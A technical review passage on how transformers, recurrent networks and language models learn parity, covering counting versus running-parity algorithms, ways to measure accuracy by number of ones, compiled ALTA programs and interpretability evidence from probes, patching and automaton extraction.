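The recency bias was necessary, since Liu and colleagues found that a scratchpad without it did not improve accuracy on longer strings. They point out that a network can ignore the scratchpad and compute its answer from all the original bits as before. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the running parities, so that 11011011 was followed by 10010010, and these models also failed on longer strings. They made errors even in the first few steps, which were no different from steps in short strings.

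Anil and colleagues traced most of the models' failures on longer strings to symbols that the current step doesn't need. When they hid all the irrelevant input bits and earlier results at each step, the models generalized perfectly to longer strings. Hiding the input bits helped more than hiding the earlier results.

These comparisons show that transformers can remain accurate on unfamiliar strings if they learn to flip a stored bit. Ordinary transformers therefore fail because of the solution they learn, not because attention generally can't handle unusual strings. But the comparisons don't isolate the effect of counting, because the scratchpad also gives the network the intermediate answers in training and lets it take one step per bit in testing. A method that processes the whole string in a few layers has neither advantage, whether or not it counts.

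Later work shows that a network needs to learn little to compute parity if it can work in steps. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to solve parity if training includes the correct intermediate steps. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) describes a model with about 200 parameters that can delete symbols. At each step, it reads the first two bits and deletes any zeros, or deletes both bits if they are ones. On 1011 it deletes the zero, leaving 111, then deletes a pair of ones, leaving 1, so the parity is odd. After training only on two-bit strings, the model was 100% accurate at every length. A conventional model, which generates its output one symbol at a time, failed on strings longer than those it was trained on, despite having far more parameters and training examples.

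Deleting pairs of ones never requires a count, so a string with 80 ones involves no situation that two-bit strings don't already cover.

### How to measure accuracy by count

To plot accuracy against the number of ones, an experimenter has to construct the test strings deliberately, because random strings almost never have the counts of interest. For example, only about one in 2.4 billion uniformly random 100-bit strings has exactly 80 ones.

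Making ones more likely, as Liu and colleagues did in one of their tests, produces the right kind of string but mixes even and odd counts. If each of T bits is independently a one with probability p, the count is even with probability

(1 + (1 − 2p)^T) / 2

If each of 40 bits is a one with probability 0.75, the probability that the number of ones is even differs from one half by less than one part in a trillion. Even when the probability of a one is 0.05, it is only 50.7%. A network that gives the same answer to all strings of this kind is therefore right about the parity of the whole string about half the time, as if it were guessing. A plot of accuracy against the probability of a one can show that a network fails on unusual strings, but not whether it gives them all the same answer.

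Anil and colleagues fixed the string length, chose a count, and shuffled that many ones into random positions, then did the same for every other count. This gave each count the same number of test strings, however rare it is in ordinary data. A sample of 100 strings per count is plenty to distinguish accuracies of 0%, 50% and 100%, since a network that guesses has about one chance in a million of being right on 20 strings in a row. The extreme counts have too few distinct strings to reach 100. Only 30 strings of 30 bits have a single one, and only one string has no ones.

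The plot needs a separate point for each number of ones. The table compares two hypothetical networks that have learned parity for 10 to 20 ones. Above 20, one always answers "odd" and the other guesses.

| Number of ones | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 21 to 26 pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, always answers "odd" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Accuracy, guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
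| Share of "odd" answers, always answers "odd" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of "odd" answers, guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Pooling in pairs also gives 50% for both networks. Pooling in threes distorts the results differently, because the group from 21 to 23 contains two odd counts and the group from 24 to 26 contains only one. The first network then scores 67% in one group and 33% in the next, an alternation caused by the grouping rather than by how the network works.

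Recording the answers as well as whether they are right is a simple safeguard, as the last two rows of the table show. The share of "odd" answers differs between the two networks even after pooling. This share cannot replace accuracy, because a network that is always right also answers "odd" about half the time over a range of counts.

Accuracy also has to be plotted separately for each network. If 13 networks always answer "even" at unfamiliar counts and 12 always answer "odd", their average accuracy is 52% at even counts and 48% at odd ones, so the averaged curve is nearly flat even though each network's own curve alternates between 0% and 100%. Liu and colleagues' published curves are averages over 25 networks. A smooth decline in such a curve could come from networks that gradually become unreliable, or from networks that each switch to a fixed answer at a slightly different count.

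A network that relies only on an exact count scores either 0% or 100% on inputs with a given number of ones. If a network scores 70% at 25 ones, the order of the bits is affecting its answer, perhaps because its count is imprecise or because it isn't counting at all. The alternation that Anil and colleagues report therefore fits exact counting better than an averaged decline does.

Some networks answer after every bit. In a string with 30 ones, the running count passes through every value from 0 to 30, so scoring all positions together mixes familiar and unfamiliar counts and gives credit for early answers that were easy anyway. The experimenter can avoid this by scoring only the final answer or by grouping the answers by running count and position. Grouping them by both would also test the association between count and position that Liu and colleagues propose.

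### Newer experiments and current language models

Shaw and colleagues varied length and count separately in 2024. Transformers trained in the ordinary way generalized to some longer strings, but not at all to strings with more ones than any string in training. The same failure at unfamiliar counts occurred in the two experiments from 2022, so it has now appeared in both fine-tuned language models and networks trained from scratch, under several training set-ups. The pattern of the failure is less certain, because only Anil and colleagues describe the alternation at single counts.

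In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) placed a marker before each bit and trained transformers to compute the parity of only the bits that followed special markers. The training sequences had 20 to 50 symbols, and the number of relevant bits ranged from 1 to a set maximum. The researchers also varied the position numbers so that training would include the large position numbers found in longer sequences. When the maximum was 8 or less, the transformers were still nearly perfect on sequences of up to 500 symbols.

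Irrelevant bits don't add to the total, so a sequence with at most 8 relevant bits has at most 8 relevant ones, however long it is. The experiment therefore supports the view that length by itself need not be an obstacle. This is consistent with counting, but equally consistent with a network that picks out the relevant bits and XORs them, because the task doesn't vary the number of ones separately from the number of relevant bits.

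Some transformers never learn parity well enough to make it worth plotting their accuracy against the number of ones. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers to give a single answer for the whole string. The networks failed even on 8-bit strings. Only 256 such strings exist, so the 65,536 training examples must have included many repeats, yet accuracy on those examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% in five runs. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the difficulty of training, because the networks did not fit even their training examples.

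Asking for only one answer may be part of the reason. A similar network in their study learned a different task, finding an edge in a graph, once it received feedback on every edge. But Liu and colleagues' parity results held up even when training revealed only a random selection of the answers along the string. Limited feedback cannot be the whole explanation, since LaMDA reached 100% with one answer per string, and Anil and colleagues write that training from scratch often gave similar results to fine-tuning in their initial experiments.

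Altabaa and colleagues also tested five large language models on parity, giving each a description of the task and three solved examples. With reasoning switched off, the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, and none solved the task at 128 bits. With reasoning switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most of the tasks in the study at sizes up to 128, and the paper does not list parity among the exceptions.

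They report these results by length. Between 8 and 128 random bits, the typical number of ones rises from 4 to 64, so the failures without reasoning have the same ambiguity as the results of Anil and colleagues' varied-length experiment. Testing the counting hypothesis on these models would require strings of a fixed length, with reasoning switched off and a separate score for each number of ones. The result would still be harder to interpret than a small network's, because nobody controls how often each count appeared in a language model's training data.

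For models that reason in writing, the way accuracy declines with length gives little evidence about whether they count. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on parity and three other tasks, using 100 random examples at each of twelve problem sizes from 2 to 500. Each model's accuracy fell roughly exponentially with problem size toward a constant level. Larger models stayed accurate on larger problems, but doubling the number of parameters less than doubled the problem size they could handle.

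A constant rate of slips would produce this pattern for parity. Suppose a model works through n bits and makes an independent mistake at each step with probability e. If each mistake reverses the parity, the final answer is right whenever the number of mistakes is even, which happens with probability

(1 + (1 − 2e)^n) / 2

With a 1% error rate per step, accuracy is 68% at 50 bits and 57% at 100, falling exponentially toward 50%. Anil and colleagues found a roughly constant error rate per step in a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model that wrote out its reasoning, after fine-tuning with worked examples in the prompt. But the formula also applies to a model that writes down a running count, because miscounting by one reverses the parity too. Laber and colleagues' curves therefore cannot show whether a model is writing down a count or a bit that it flips.

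These models' written steps are more direct evidence, and they can follow whatever method the prompt demonstrates. Anil and colleagues turned parity into a story about a coin that people either flip or leave alone. Their examples demonstrated running parity by stating whether the coin showed heads or tails after each person. A pretrained LaMDA model copied this format for up to 20 people, with accuracy well above chance. Anil and colleagues contrast their prompt with an earlier one by Wei and colleagues, whose examples solved the same puzzle by count-then-modulo, adding up the flips and then checking whether the total was even.

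## Comparison with networks whose algorithm is known

To interpret an accuracy-by-count curve, we need to know what curve each algorithm would produce. Shaw and colleagues obtained these curves by building transformers that follow a chosen algorithm, and by training others on the algorithm's intermediate steps. They trained ordinary transformers on the same strings with only the answers, and compared the results. They concluded that all the ordinary transformers behaved like a network that counts the ones. Their evidence supports this for only half of them, and imperfectly even for those.

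### How ALTA turns a program into weights

An ALTA program has three parts: variables stored at each position in the string, attention heads that bring in values from other positions, and rules the MLP uses to update the variables. One rule in the running-parity program changes a position's stored bit from 0 to 1 if the position is unfinished and its left neighbour is finished and stores a 1.

The compiler gives every possible value of a variable its own slot in the activation vector, which contains 1 if the variable has that value and 0 otherwise. Each rule becomes one hidden unit of the MLP. The unit adds up the slots for its conditions and subtracts one less than the number of conditions. The rule above has four conditions, so its unit gives 4 − 3 = 1 if all four hold and 0 or less if any fails. The activation function turns negative values into 0. When the unit outputs 1, its output weights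 replace the old value with the new one. All layers share the same weights, so a program can repeat its rules as a loop.

Shaw and colleagues wrote three programs for parity. Sum + Modulo counts the ones and takes the count modulo 2 in a single layer, with the count c encoded as 1/(c+1). The other two compute running parity, one position per layer. Sequential (Absolute) finds the left neighbour by its position number, and Sequential (Relative) finds it by its relative position, one step to the left.

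### Minimal programs

The compiled networks are right on every string, so they cannot show how an algorithm fails when training is incomplete. Shaw and colleagues therefore used minimal versions, which keep only the rules needed for the training strings. They also gave default values to variables that depend on position numbers absent from training.

They support this procedure with a proof about training an MLP to reproduce a program's steps, with a small penalty on the size of its weights. If a rule never applies, its weights don't affect the errors, so training can remove the rule and lower the penalty by shrinking them. If every rule and condition is needed in training, a small change to any single weight increases the total loss. The program's weights are then a local minimum with respect to changes in one weight at a time, although training may not find it. The proof covers only variables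 with a fixed list of values, so it doesn't strictly apply to Sum + Modulo, where attention outputs a numerical average.

With training strings of up to 20 bits, each program loses something different:

- **Sum + Modulo** keeps its rules for the counts that occurred in training. The stored answer starts at 0, so only odd counts need a rule to change it, and the minimal program has such rules for 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19. With more than 20 ones, it always answers "even".
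- **Sequential (Absolute)** has no usable position numbers after position 20. The chain of stored bits breaks there, whatever the number of ones.
- **Sequential (Relative)** loses nothing. The two strings 10 and 11 are enough to use all seven of its rules, so the program works at any length if the network has enough layers.

### Learning from the program's steps

Minimal programs are predictions about what a network could learn, and Shaw and colleagues tested them with trace supervision. They ran each program on the training strings, recorded the variables before and after every MLP step, and trained an MLP to compute the values after each step from the values before it. They then put the trained MLP into a transformer and compiled the other weights, including attention, from the program.

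The training strings had 0 to 20 bits and the test strings had 0 to 40. Both sets had roughly the same number of strings for each number of ones. The table gives the accuracy after trace supervision from each program.

| Test strings | Sum + Modulo | Sequential (Absolute) | Sequential (Relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| More than 20 bits | 78% | 52% | 100% |
| More than 20 ones | 50% | 51% | 100% |

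These results match the minimal programs. Sequential (Relative) works on every string, and Sequential (Absolute) is right about half the time on any longer string. Sum + Modulo handles longer strings if they have at most 20 ones.

The 78% accuracy for Sum + Modulo is an average over strings whose number of ones appeared in training and strings whose number did not. If the network was always right up to 20 ones and right half the time above that, about 56% of the longer test strings must have had 20 ones or fewer, since 0.56 × 100% + 0.44 × 50% = 78%.

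Sum + Modulo was also the hardest program to learn. Its MLP trained for 400,000 steps, compared with 50,000 for each of the sequential programs. Shaw and colleagues also changed the program to store the count as a separate category for each number, because the MLP computed the parity more easily from a category than from a numerical value. This fits the theoretical expectation that the modulo step is the hard part of computing parity by counting.

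Trace supervision shows which parts of an algorithm the training strings leave undetermined, but not which algorithm a transformer would learn on its own, because the experimenters choose the algorithm and supply the attention weights. The sequential networks, for example, did not have to learn to attend one position to the left.

### Transformers trained only on the answers

Shaw and colleagues trained eight kinds of transformer in the ordinary way. The networks had 8 or 40 layers, used relative or absolute positions, and either shared weights across layers or did not. All eight scored 100% on strings of up to 20 bits.

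The last column of the table below gives estimated accuracy on long strings with familiar counts (at most 20 ones), which the paper doesn't list separately. The estimate assumes, as above, that these made up 56% of the long test strings. In the first row, accuracy was 60% on all long strings and 51% on those with more than 20 ones, so it must have been about 67% on the rest.

| Positions | Layers | Shared weights | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones | More than 20 bits, at most 20 ones (estimate) |
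|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 8 | No | 60% | 51% | 67% |
| Relative | 8 | Yes | 65% | 52% | 75% |
| Relative | 40 | No | 55% | 51% | 58% |
| Relative | 40 | Yes | 54% | 48% | 59% |
| Absolute | 8 | No | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Absolute | 8 | Yes | 50% | 52% | 48% |
| Absolute | 40 | No | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| Absolute | 40 | Yes | 52% | 51% | 53% |

Shaw and colleagues write that all the variants behave like the minimal Sum + Modulo program, with some success on longer strings and none on strings with more than 20 ones. The relative-position networks show this pattern, but the absolute-position networks don't generalize to longer strings at all, according to the paper's appendix.

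#### Relative positions

The best evidence that the relative-position networks count comes from their answers at individual counts. Once strings have slightly more than 20 ones, the networks start giving the same answer to every string, either always "even" or always "odd". Their accuracy therefore alternates between 0% and 100% as the count rises, much as Anil and colleagues found with LaMDA. Guessing would not produce this pattern, but theory predicts it when a growing count is fed into an MLP with GELU units, which these networks have.

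Computing running parity with relative positions would not make a network fail at 21 ones in particular. If the network had too few layers, its errors would depend on the string's length and the arrangement of its bits, so it wouldn't give the same answer for every string with many ones.

However, the match with Sum + Modulo is far from exact. A network that had learned that program would be right on nearly all long strings with at most 20 ones. By the estimate above, the relative-position networks were right on only 58% to 75% of them. As Shaw and colleagues say, these networks succeeded on longer strings only when the count was familiar, but they often failed on familiar counts too.

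One possible reason is that the training set links the number of ones to the number of zeros. The only string of up to 20 bits with 20 ones is all ones, so it must appear many times in the training set to give that count its share, whereas over 350,000 strings of up to 20 bits have exactly 10 ones. The test set can include 40-bit strings with 20 ones and 20 zeros, but in training 20 ones never occur with any zeros. Sum + Modulo ignores zeros, but a trained network whose attention gives them a little weight would miscount the ones in such strings.

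If this explanation is right, the networks count the ones, but imperfectly. The same shortfall could also arise if they use some other quantity that usually rises with the count. Plotting accuracy against the number of zeros, with the number of ones fixed, would show whether the zeros cause the shortfall, but not what the networks compute from the ones.

#### Absolute positions

The absolute-position networks' scores fit Sequential (Absolute) at least as well as Sum + Modulo. Networks trained with trace supervision from Sequential (Absolute) scored 52% on longer strings and 51% on strings with more than 20 ones. The ordinary networks scored 49% to 52% and 50% to 52% on the same two tests, and the 40-layer network with shared weights scored exactly 52% and 51%.

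This doesn't mean that these networks compute running parity. The 8-layer ones couldn't do it one position at a time, since a 20-bit string needs 19 layers. A simpler explanation is that training never set the encodings of positions 21 to 40, so they disrupt whatever method the network uses. They can interfere with attention or the parity step in a network that counts, and they break the link between neighbours in one that flips a stored bit.

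The test strings can't separate these possibilities. Their length can grow while the count stays at a familiar value, but any string with more than 20 ones is also longer than 20 bits. Anil and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the length at 30 bits and including only some of the counts in training, which makes their design the more useful test for absolute-position networks.

Another solution is to train all the position encodings. Zhou and colleagues did this by placing several examples in a row in each training input and shifting them to random positions. But their transformers failed to fit even the training strings when they had to give the parity directly, so the experiment can't show how a successful absolute-position network handles new counts.

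The paper plots answers by number of ones only for the relative-position networks. The average accuracy of the absolute-position networks is not evidence that they count. If they also gave the same answer to every string with more than 20 ones, but varied their answers on equally long strings with fewer ones, that would be some evidence for counting.

### Fewer rules or fewer layers

The minimal Sequential (Relative) program has 7 rules and the minimal Sum + Modulo program has 31. If training favoured the program with the fewest rules, the transformers should have resembled the sequential one. They looked more like Sum + Modulo, so Shaw and colleagues conclude that training doesn't favour simplicity, as measured by the number of ALTA rules. In this case, it seems to favour the algorithm that needs the fewest layers.

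The two numbers are less comparable than they appear. An 8-layer network has too few layers to run the sequential program on 20-bit strings, so four of the eight networks could not have learned it. If the layers have separate weights, a network has to learn the program's seven rules again in every layer. That makes 133 rules for 19 layers, compared with 31 for Sum + Modulo. The sequential program is both possible and shorter than Sum + Modulo only for the two 40-layer networks with shared weights, and one of those uses absolute positions, which makes its failures uninformative.

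The conclusion therefore depends mainly on one configuration, with 40 layers, shared weights and relative positions. It scored 54% on longer strings and 48% on strings with more than 20 ones, so it clearly didn't learn Sequential (Relative), which would have scored 100% on both. But it is also one of the worst matches for Sum + Modulo, because it was right on only an estimated 59% of long strings with familiar counts (see the table).

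The number of rules also depends on the programming language. The 31 rules in Sum + Modulo appear to consist of ten that give the answer for odd counts and 21 that clear the attention output before the next layer, one for each count from 0 to 20. In a language with a built-in sine function, a single rule could replace the ten for odd counts.

Zhou and colleagues proposed that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the training data, as measured in their language RASP-L. They designed RASP-L to contain only operations that a transformer can easily learn in a single pass, so it has no loops. Running parity therefore has no short program in RASP-L, whereas ALTA can express it as a loop of seven rules. The result from Shaw and colleagues is evidence against measuring program length by the number of ALTA rules, but it doesn't refute Zhou and colleagues' proposal. Zhou and colleagues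 also suggest that the number of parallel steps a program needs might be a better measure than its length, which would fit the parity results.

Shaw and colleagues found a similar pattern on SCAN, a test in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Their ALTA program for SCAN uses up to 512 layers, and even its minimal form gets every test example right in the hardest versions of the task. Transformers trained in the ordinary way scored at most 13% on those versions. These transformers fitted the training data with as few as two layers, and adding more, up to 256 in each half of the network, didn't help.

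#### Preference or failure to find the program

A network might learn a shallow algorithm because that algorithm scores better on the training objective, or because training never reaches the deeper one. To separate these possibilities, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) used an objective that explicitly rewards simple solutions. Using the same kind of parity data, they trained 42-layer transformers to minimise the number of bits needed to describe both the network's weights and its errors on the training answers.

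Some networks started from random weights, and one started from weights compiled from the sequential program. All of them computed parity correctly on every training string.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on 21 to 40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Correct answers only | – | 56.4% |
| Random | Correct answers and a short description | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
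| Sequential program | Correct answers and a short description | 870 | 100% |

By this measure, the sequential program is over 3,000 times simpler than the solution that training found from random weights. It also scores far better on the objective, but the optimiser never reaches it. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent didn't help either. The network fitted the training data much worse and scored 49.6% on longer strings.

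Ordinary training may fail to find the sequential program for the same reason. In that case, transformers would learn shallow algorithms because gradient descent can build them more easily, even when training rewards simplicity. The 2025 figures combine results for all strings of 21 to 40 bits, so they can't show whether the failures began at an unfamiliar number of ones.

Some other networks repeat the same layers more times on longer inputs. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), such networks handled longer inputs better than standard next-token models on every task in the study, including parity. The standard models included a version with shared layers, so sharing weights doesn't explain the difference. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) uses the same schedule for parity, with n repetitions for a string of n bits. Training gives the network only the final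 parity, not the running parities.

Matching the number of steps to the length of the string therefore seems to help more than using a large fixed number of layers. But a network that receives all the bits at the start could still use its extra repetitions for something other than computing a running parity. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) describes a stricter set-up in which the network receives one new symbol per repetition and must process the string in order. A network trained this way would be a useful addition to the ALTA comparison because it would learn its own attention weights, unlike the networks with trace supervision, and the experimenters would still know the order in which it handles the bits.

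### The programs outside the comparison

The comparison can only identify which of the three reference programs best matches a network. For the relative-position networks, that is fairly clearly Sum + Modulo, because neither sequential program leads to a fixed answer above 20 ones. This is weaker evidence that the networks actually count the ones and then take the modulo, since other algorithms might match them better.

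Shaw and colleagues left out Chiang and Cholak's design, which also begins by adding up the ones but then uses attention to odd and even positions instead of a modulo step. They did so because ALTA has to limit numerical values to a fixed list, so their version of the design would need more rules as strings grew longer. They add that the design is hard to learn in practice and requires special position encodings. These are reasons to think the design is an unlikely match, but Shaw and colleagues didn't test it.

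The comparison didn't include a tree either, although one would fit into eight layers. With relative positions, five layers are enough for 32 bits, and training on 20-bit strings would use all five. A network that had learned the tree exactly would be right on every string of up to 32 bits, including those with 21 to 32 ones. The relative-position networks gave a fixed answer once the number of ones rose slightly above 20, so they can't have been using such a tree. A hybrid that counts within blocks is harder to rule out, because its predictions depend on the size of the blocks and on how the network combines them.

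Researchers can try to extract a program from the network itself instead of comparing the network with a list of programs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrite a trained transformer as a program in RASP, the language on which RASP-L is based. They then intervene on the program's parts to find a small subset that is enough to reproduce the transformer's behaviour. When small transformers generalize to longer inputs, the method often recovers simple programs from them. The parity networks in the ALTA study mostly fail on longer inputs, so they would be a harder case.

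## What inspection of the internals has found

Neither of the 2022 studies reported finding a count inside a network trained on parity. Liu and colleagues looked at attention patterns in some of their trained transformers, but did not attempt a full analysis and wrote that they could interpret only "a small number of simple models".

The attention patterns that Liu and colleagues published come from a different task from parity, called gridworld. A walker on a row of squares is told to move left or right, and a move has no effect if the walker is already at that end of the row. The network has to track the walker's position. In the first layer of a trained transformer, Liu and colleagues found a head that spread its attention evenly over all the moves so far, as a head that adds them up would. In the fourth layer, they found heads that picked out the times when the walker was at the left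 or right end. Both features match their theoretical construction for gridworld.

The parity networks had the same architecture and similar training, so they plausibly also add up the ones using attention spread evenly over the input. An attention pattern shows only where a head gets its information, not what later layers do with it. Patterns from the parity networks would still help distinguish counting from a tree of XORs, which needs heads that focus on single positions 1, 2, 4 or more places back.

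### Small feedforward networks

Rumelhart and colleagues reported in 1986 that the hidden units of small parity networks tend to switch on when the input has more than a certain number of ones. A 2026 reproduction, cybertronai's *N-bit parity*, only partly confirmed this. Its networks had four inputs, four hidden units and one output, and were trained on all 16 four-bit strings.

The reproduction describes one successful network in detail. Two of its hidden units detect counts, with one switching on at about two ones and the other switching off at about three. The other two are most active at intermediate counts, but their activity also depends on which bits are ones. One of them responds strongly to only some of the strings with one or three ones. The network therefore combines counting with recognizing particular strings, although it answers correctly for all 16 strings.

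To compare runs, cybertronai scored how steadily the hidden units' activity rises or falls with the count, with 1.0 for a perfect match to the 1986 design. Ten runs scored between 0.20 and 0.90, with a median of 0.60. Among the runs that learned parity, the lowest score was 0.45. These scores probably overstate the support for the counting hypothesis, because the hidden units started with different biases, spread evenly over the range of counts. Without those starting biases, the units tended to converge on the same feature.

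These networks are also too small to support many conclusions about strings of 30 or 100 bits. Three of five runs succeeded at four bits, one of five at six bits and none at seven.

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) examines a case where counting would have been the most efficient solution, but training apparently produced a different one. The task was sparse parity, in which only a few of the input bits matter and the network must learn which ones. Three of the 40 input bits mattered, and the networks had 1,000 hidden units. The networks first fitted the 1,000 training examples without generalizing, then much later became accurate on new strings, a delayed jump known as grokking.

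Merrill and colleagues looked for the units responsible by removing hidden units, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. After the jump, only 6 units remained in three of the five runs and 8 in the other two.

Eight units are enough to recognise each combination of three bits separately, since there are 2 × 2 × 2 of them. Merrill and colleagues also found a way to do this with six. They suggest that the trained networks use some version of these circuits, which amount to a table of combinations. A counting circuit would need only four units. If each bit is +1 or −1 and X is the sum of the three relevant bits, the circuit computes

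1 + 2(X − 1)+ − (X + 1)+ − (−X − 1)+

For the four possible values of X, −3, −1, 1 and 3, the result is −1, 1, −1 and 1 respectively, which is the parity in this notation. None of the five runs ended with four units.

The number of units is weak evidence about what they compute, since a counting circuit with a few duplicate units could also have six or eight. The weights would be better evidence, because every unit that receives the sum X gives the three relevant bits equal weights, but six units in the eight-unit table must give them weights of different signs. The finding also applies only to short parities. If 20 bits mattered, a table of combinations would need more than a million units, while counting would need about 20.

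### Recurrent networks

The clearest internal evidence comes from recurrent networks and favours running parity. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 100 hidden units on all 2,046 strings of up to 10 bits. The network also gave correct answers for much longer strings, up to the 10,000 bits they tested.

To see how it did this, they recorded the hidden state after each string at many points in training. They treated each distinct hidden state as a state of a finite automaton, a machine that moves among a fixed set of states as it reads symbols. Early in training, the automaton grew into a tree in which each string led to its own state, as if the network were memorising the answers one by one. The states began to merge at about the time the training error reached zero. Eventually every new bit led to an existing state, and the automaton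 stopped growing.

This explains why the network works on strings of any length. The next hidden state depends only on the current one and the next bit, so if two strings lead to the same hidden state, the same later bits produce the same outputs. Once no new states can appear, a string of 10,000 bits only takes the network through states it already learned to handle correctly in training.

The final automaton had far more than two states, but when van Rossem and Saxe combined all states that behave identically, only two remained, one for an even number of ones and one for an odd number. Such a network cannot keep a full count, because each new total would need a new state.

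Training rewarded only correct answers on short strings, yet hidden states merged. Van Rossem and Saxe argue that this follows from the smoothness of the network. Suppose two strings have the same parity, and the network is right about the first but not the second. Small changes in the hidden state cause small changes in the output, so moving the second string's state toward the first's is a quick way to correct the error. Strings of different parity need different answers, so their states stay apart. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of states merged, and in every pair the correct answers for all continuations were the same for both strings.

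Their theory also predicts that merging requires enough training data and small enough starting weights. When they varied both, accuracy on 100-bit strings jumped from 50% to 100% across a sharp boundary, although every network had fitted its training strings. A recurrent network can therefore fit short strings perfectly without learning running parity.

The merging was incomplete for short strings, so the hidden states after 1 and 111 may well have stayed different. If so, a probe trained on short strings could detect something about the count, even though computing parity doesn't require the count.

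The account doesn't carry over directly to transformers, which have no single hidden state updated by one rule. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe found that the attention patterns merged but the hidden states did not clearly merge.

### Transformers that track permutations

Li and colleagues came closer to testing how transformers compute something like parity. They fine-tuned language models to track the order of three or five objects through a sequence of 100 rearrangements, or permutations. A permutation is even if it takes an even number of two-object swaps and odd if it takes an odd number.

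This is a property of a permutation, but it can be computed as the parity of a bit string. If we write 1 for each odd permutation in the sequence and 0 for each even one, the final arrangement is odd exactly when the resulting string has an odd number of ones. A model that works out whether the final arrangement is even or odd is therefore solving the bit-string problem as part of a larger task.

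Li and colleagues found two types of model. One type combines neighbouring permutations in a tree. The other first works out whether the result is even or odd, in a few layers, and then uses a tree-like procedure for the rest. They separated the two types with activation patching, as follows:

1. They ran the model on a sequence, then on a copy with a different first permutation, which changed the final arrangement.
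2. In one layer of the second run, they replaced the activations at the first t positions with those from the first run.
3. They checked whether the model returned to its original answer, and repeated this for every layer and every t.

In a tree, information about the first permutation moves twice as far with each layer, so the number of positions the experimenter has to restore also doubles. Models of the first type showed this pattern. In models of the second type, restoring that many positions brought back only part of the answer. The predicted arrangement still had the wrong parity (even or odd), because information about parity had already reached the last position through an earlier layer.

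Probes gave the same classification. A linear probe could detect whether the arrangement was even or odd from the early layers in models of the second type, but only at the last layer or not at all in models of the first type. Some training runs that differed only in the order of the examples produced different types.

The second type also had what Li and colleagues call parity heads, which are attention heads that focused on the odd permutations. In the corresponding bit string, this means attending to the ones, as the first step of count-then-modulo requires. The heads' attention doesn't show how later layers turn the result into even or odd, so a count remains a reasonable guess. Li and colleagues caution that finding the patterns expected from an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses it.

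The same patching method could show whether a transformer trained on bit strings counts the ones or uses a tree of XORs. In this proposed test, the experimenter would flip the first bit of a 16-bit string and then try to undo the effect by restoring positions after each layer. If the network uses a tree that combines values 1, 2, 4 and 8 places apart, the predicted number of positions to restore is 2 after the first layer, 4 after the second, 8 after the third and all 16 after the fourth. If the first layer instead adds up all the ones, the flip would already affect the last position after that layer, and restoring the first 15 positions from that layer on would not undo it.

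### Transformers trained on parity

Some researchers have tried to extract automata from transformers, as van Rossem and Saxe did from recurrent networks. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) builds an automaton by querying the trained transformer on chosen strings, and reports that the automaton faithfully matches transformers that have learned their task. It also notes that transformers failed to learn parity in several earlier experiments. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) includes parity among its tasks, but its transformers apparently did not learn it either, so the extracted automaton can't show how a successful network computes parity.

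Even a successfully extracted automaton would add little to what the network's behaviour already shows. Any network that is always right gives the same two-state automaton once redundant states are removed. A network that is right up to 20 ones and then always answers "even" would give a chain of 21 states, one for each count from 0 to 20, with the last state also covering all higher counts. The chain would look like a counter, but the curve of accuracy by count contains the same information.

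*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) describes an experiment on a transformer that applies the same layers 42 times to a parity problem. After each repetition, the experiment records the hidden state at the answer position and how strongly the network favours the correct parity over the wrong one. These recordings can show when an answer forms. To find out whether the network forms it by counting the ones, an experimenter would also need to vary the number of ones and change the hidden state.

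### Counts inside language models

Language models appear to hold explicit counts in at least some tasks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model needs the number of characters already on the current line, but it receives text in multi-character chunks. The paper found that the model represents this number as a position along a curve in its activation space, with different features active for different ranges of the count. Interventions on the model's activations supported this account.

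A parity network that stored its count this way might learn the modulo step more easily than one that stored it as a single number, as happened in the trace-supervision experiments of Shaw and colleagues.

Several studies from 2026 report that probes can read the correct count from a language model that gives the wrong one. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how often a word appeared in a list of ten identical words. Llama-3.2-1B output 8. Yet from the first layer on, linear probes trained on lists of different lengths predicted the true number from the activations at the last position with R² above 0.99 (1 is perfect prediction).

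Venkatesh traced the error to an MLP near the end of the network. The model's provisional answer was 12 before this MLP and 8 after it. Switching the MLP off changed the model's answer. But 12 is also wrong, so the MLP did not simply replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

It is also unclear whether the probe found a count or the length of the prompt, because in a list of identical words the number of words determines the length. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) varied the count, the length of the passage and the number of distracting words separately, and the probes were still nearly perfect. When Qwen3-8B had to choose among the digits 1 to 9, it picked the right one 13.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, while rounding the probe's prediction gave the right one 98.7% of the time.

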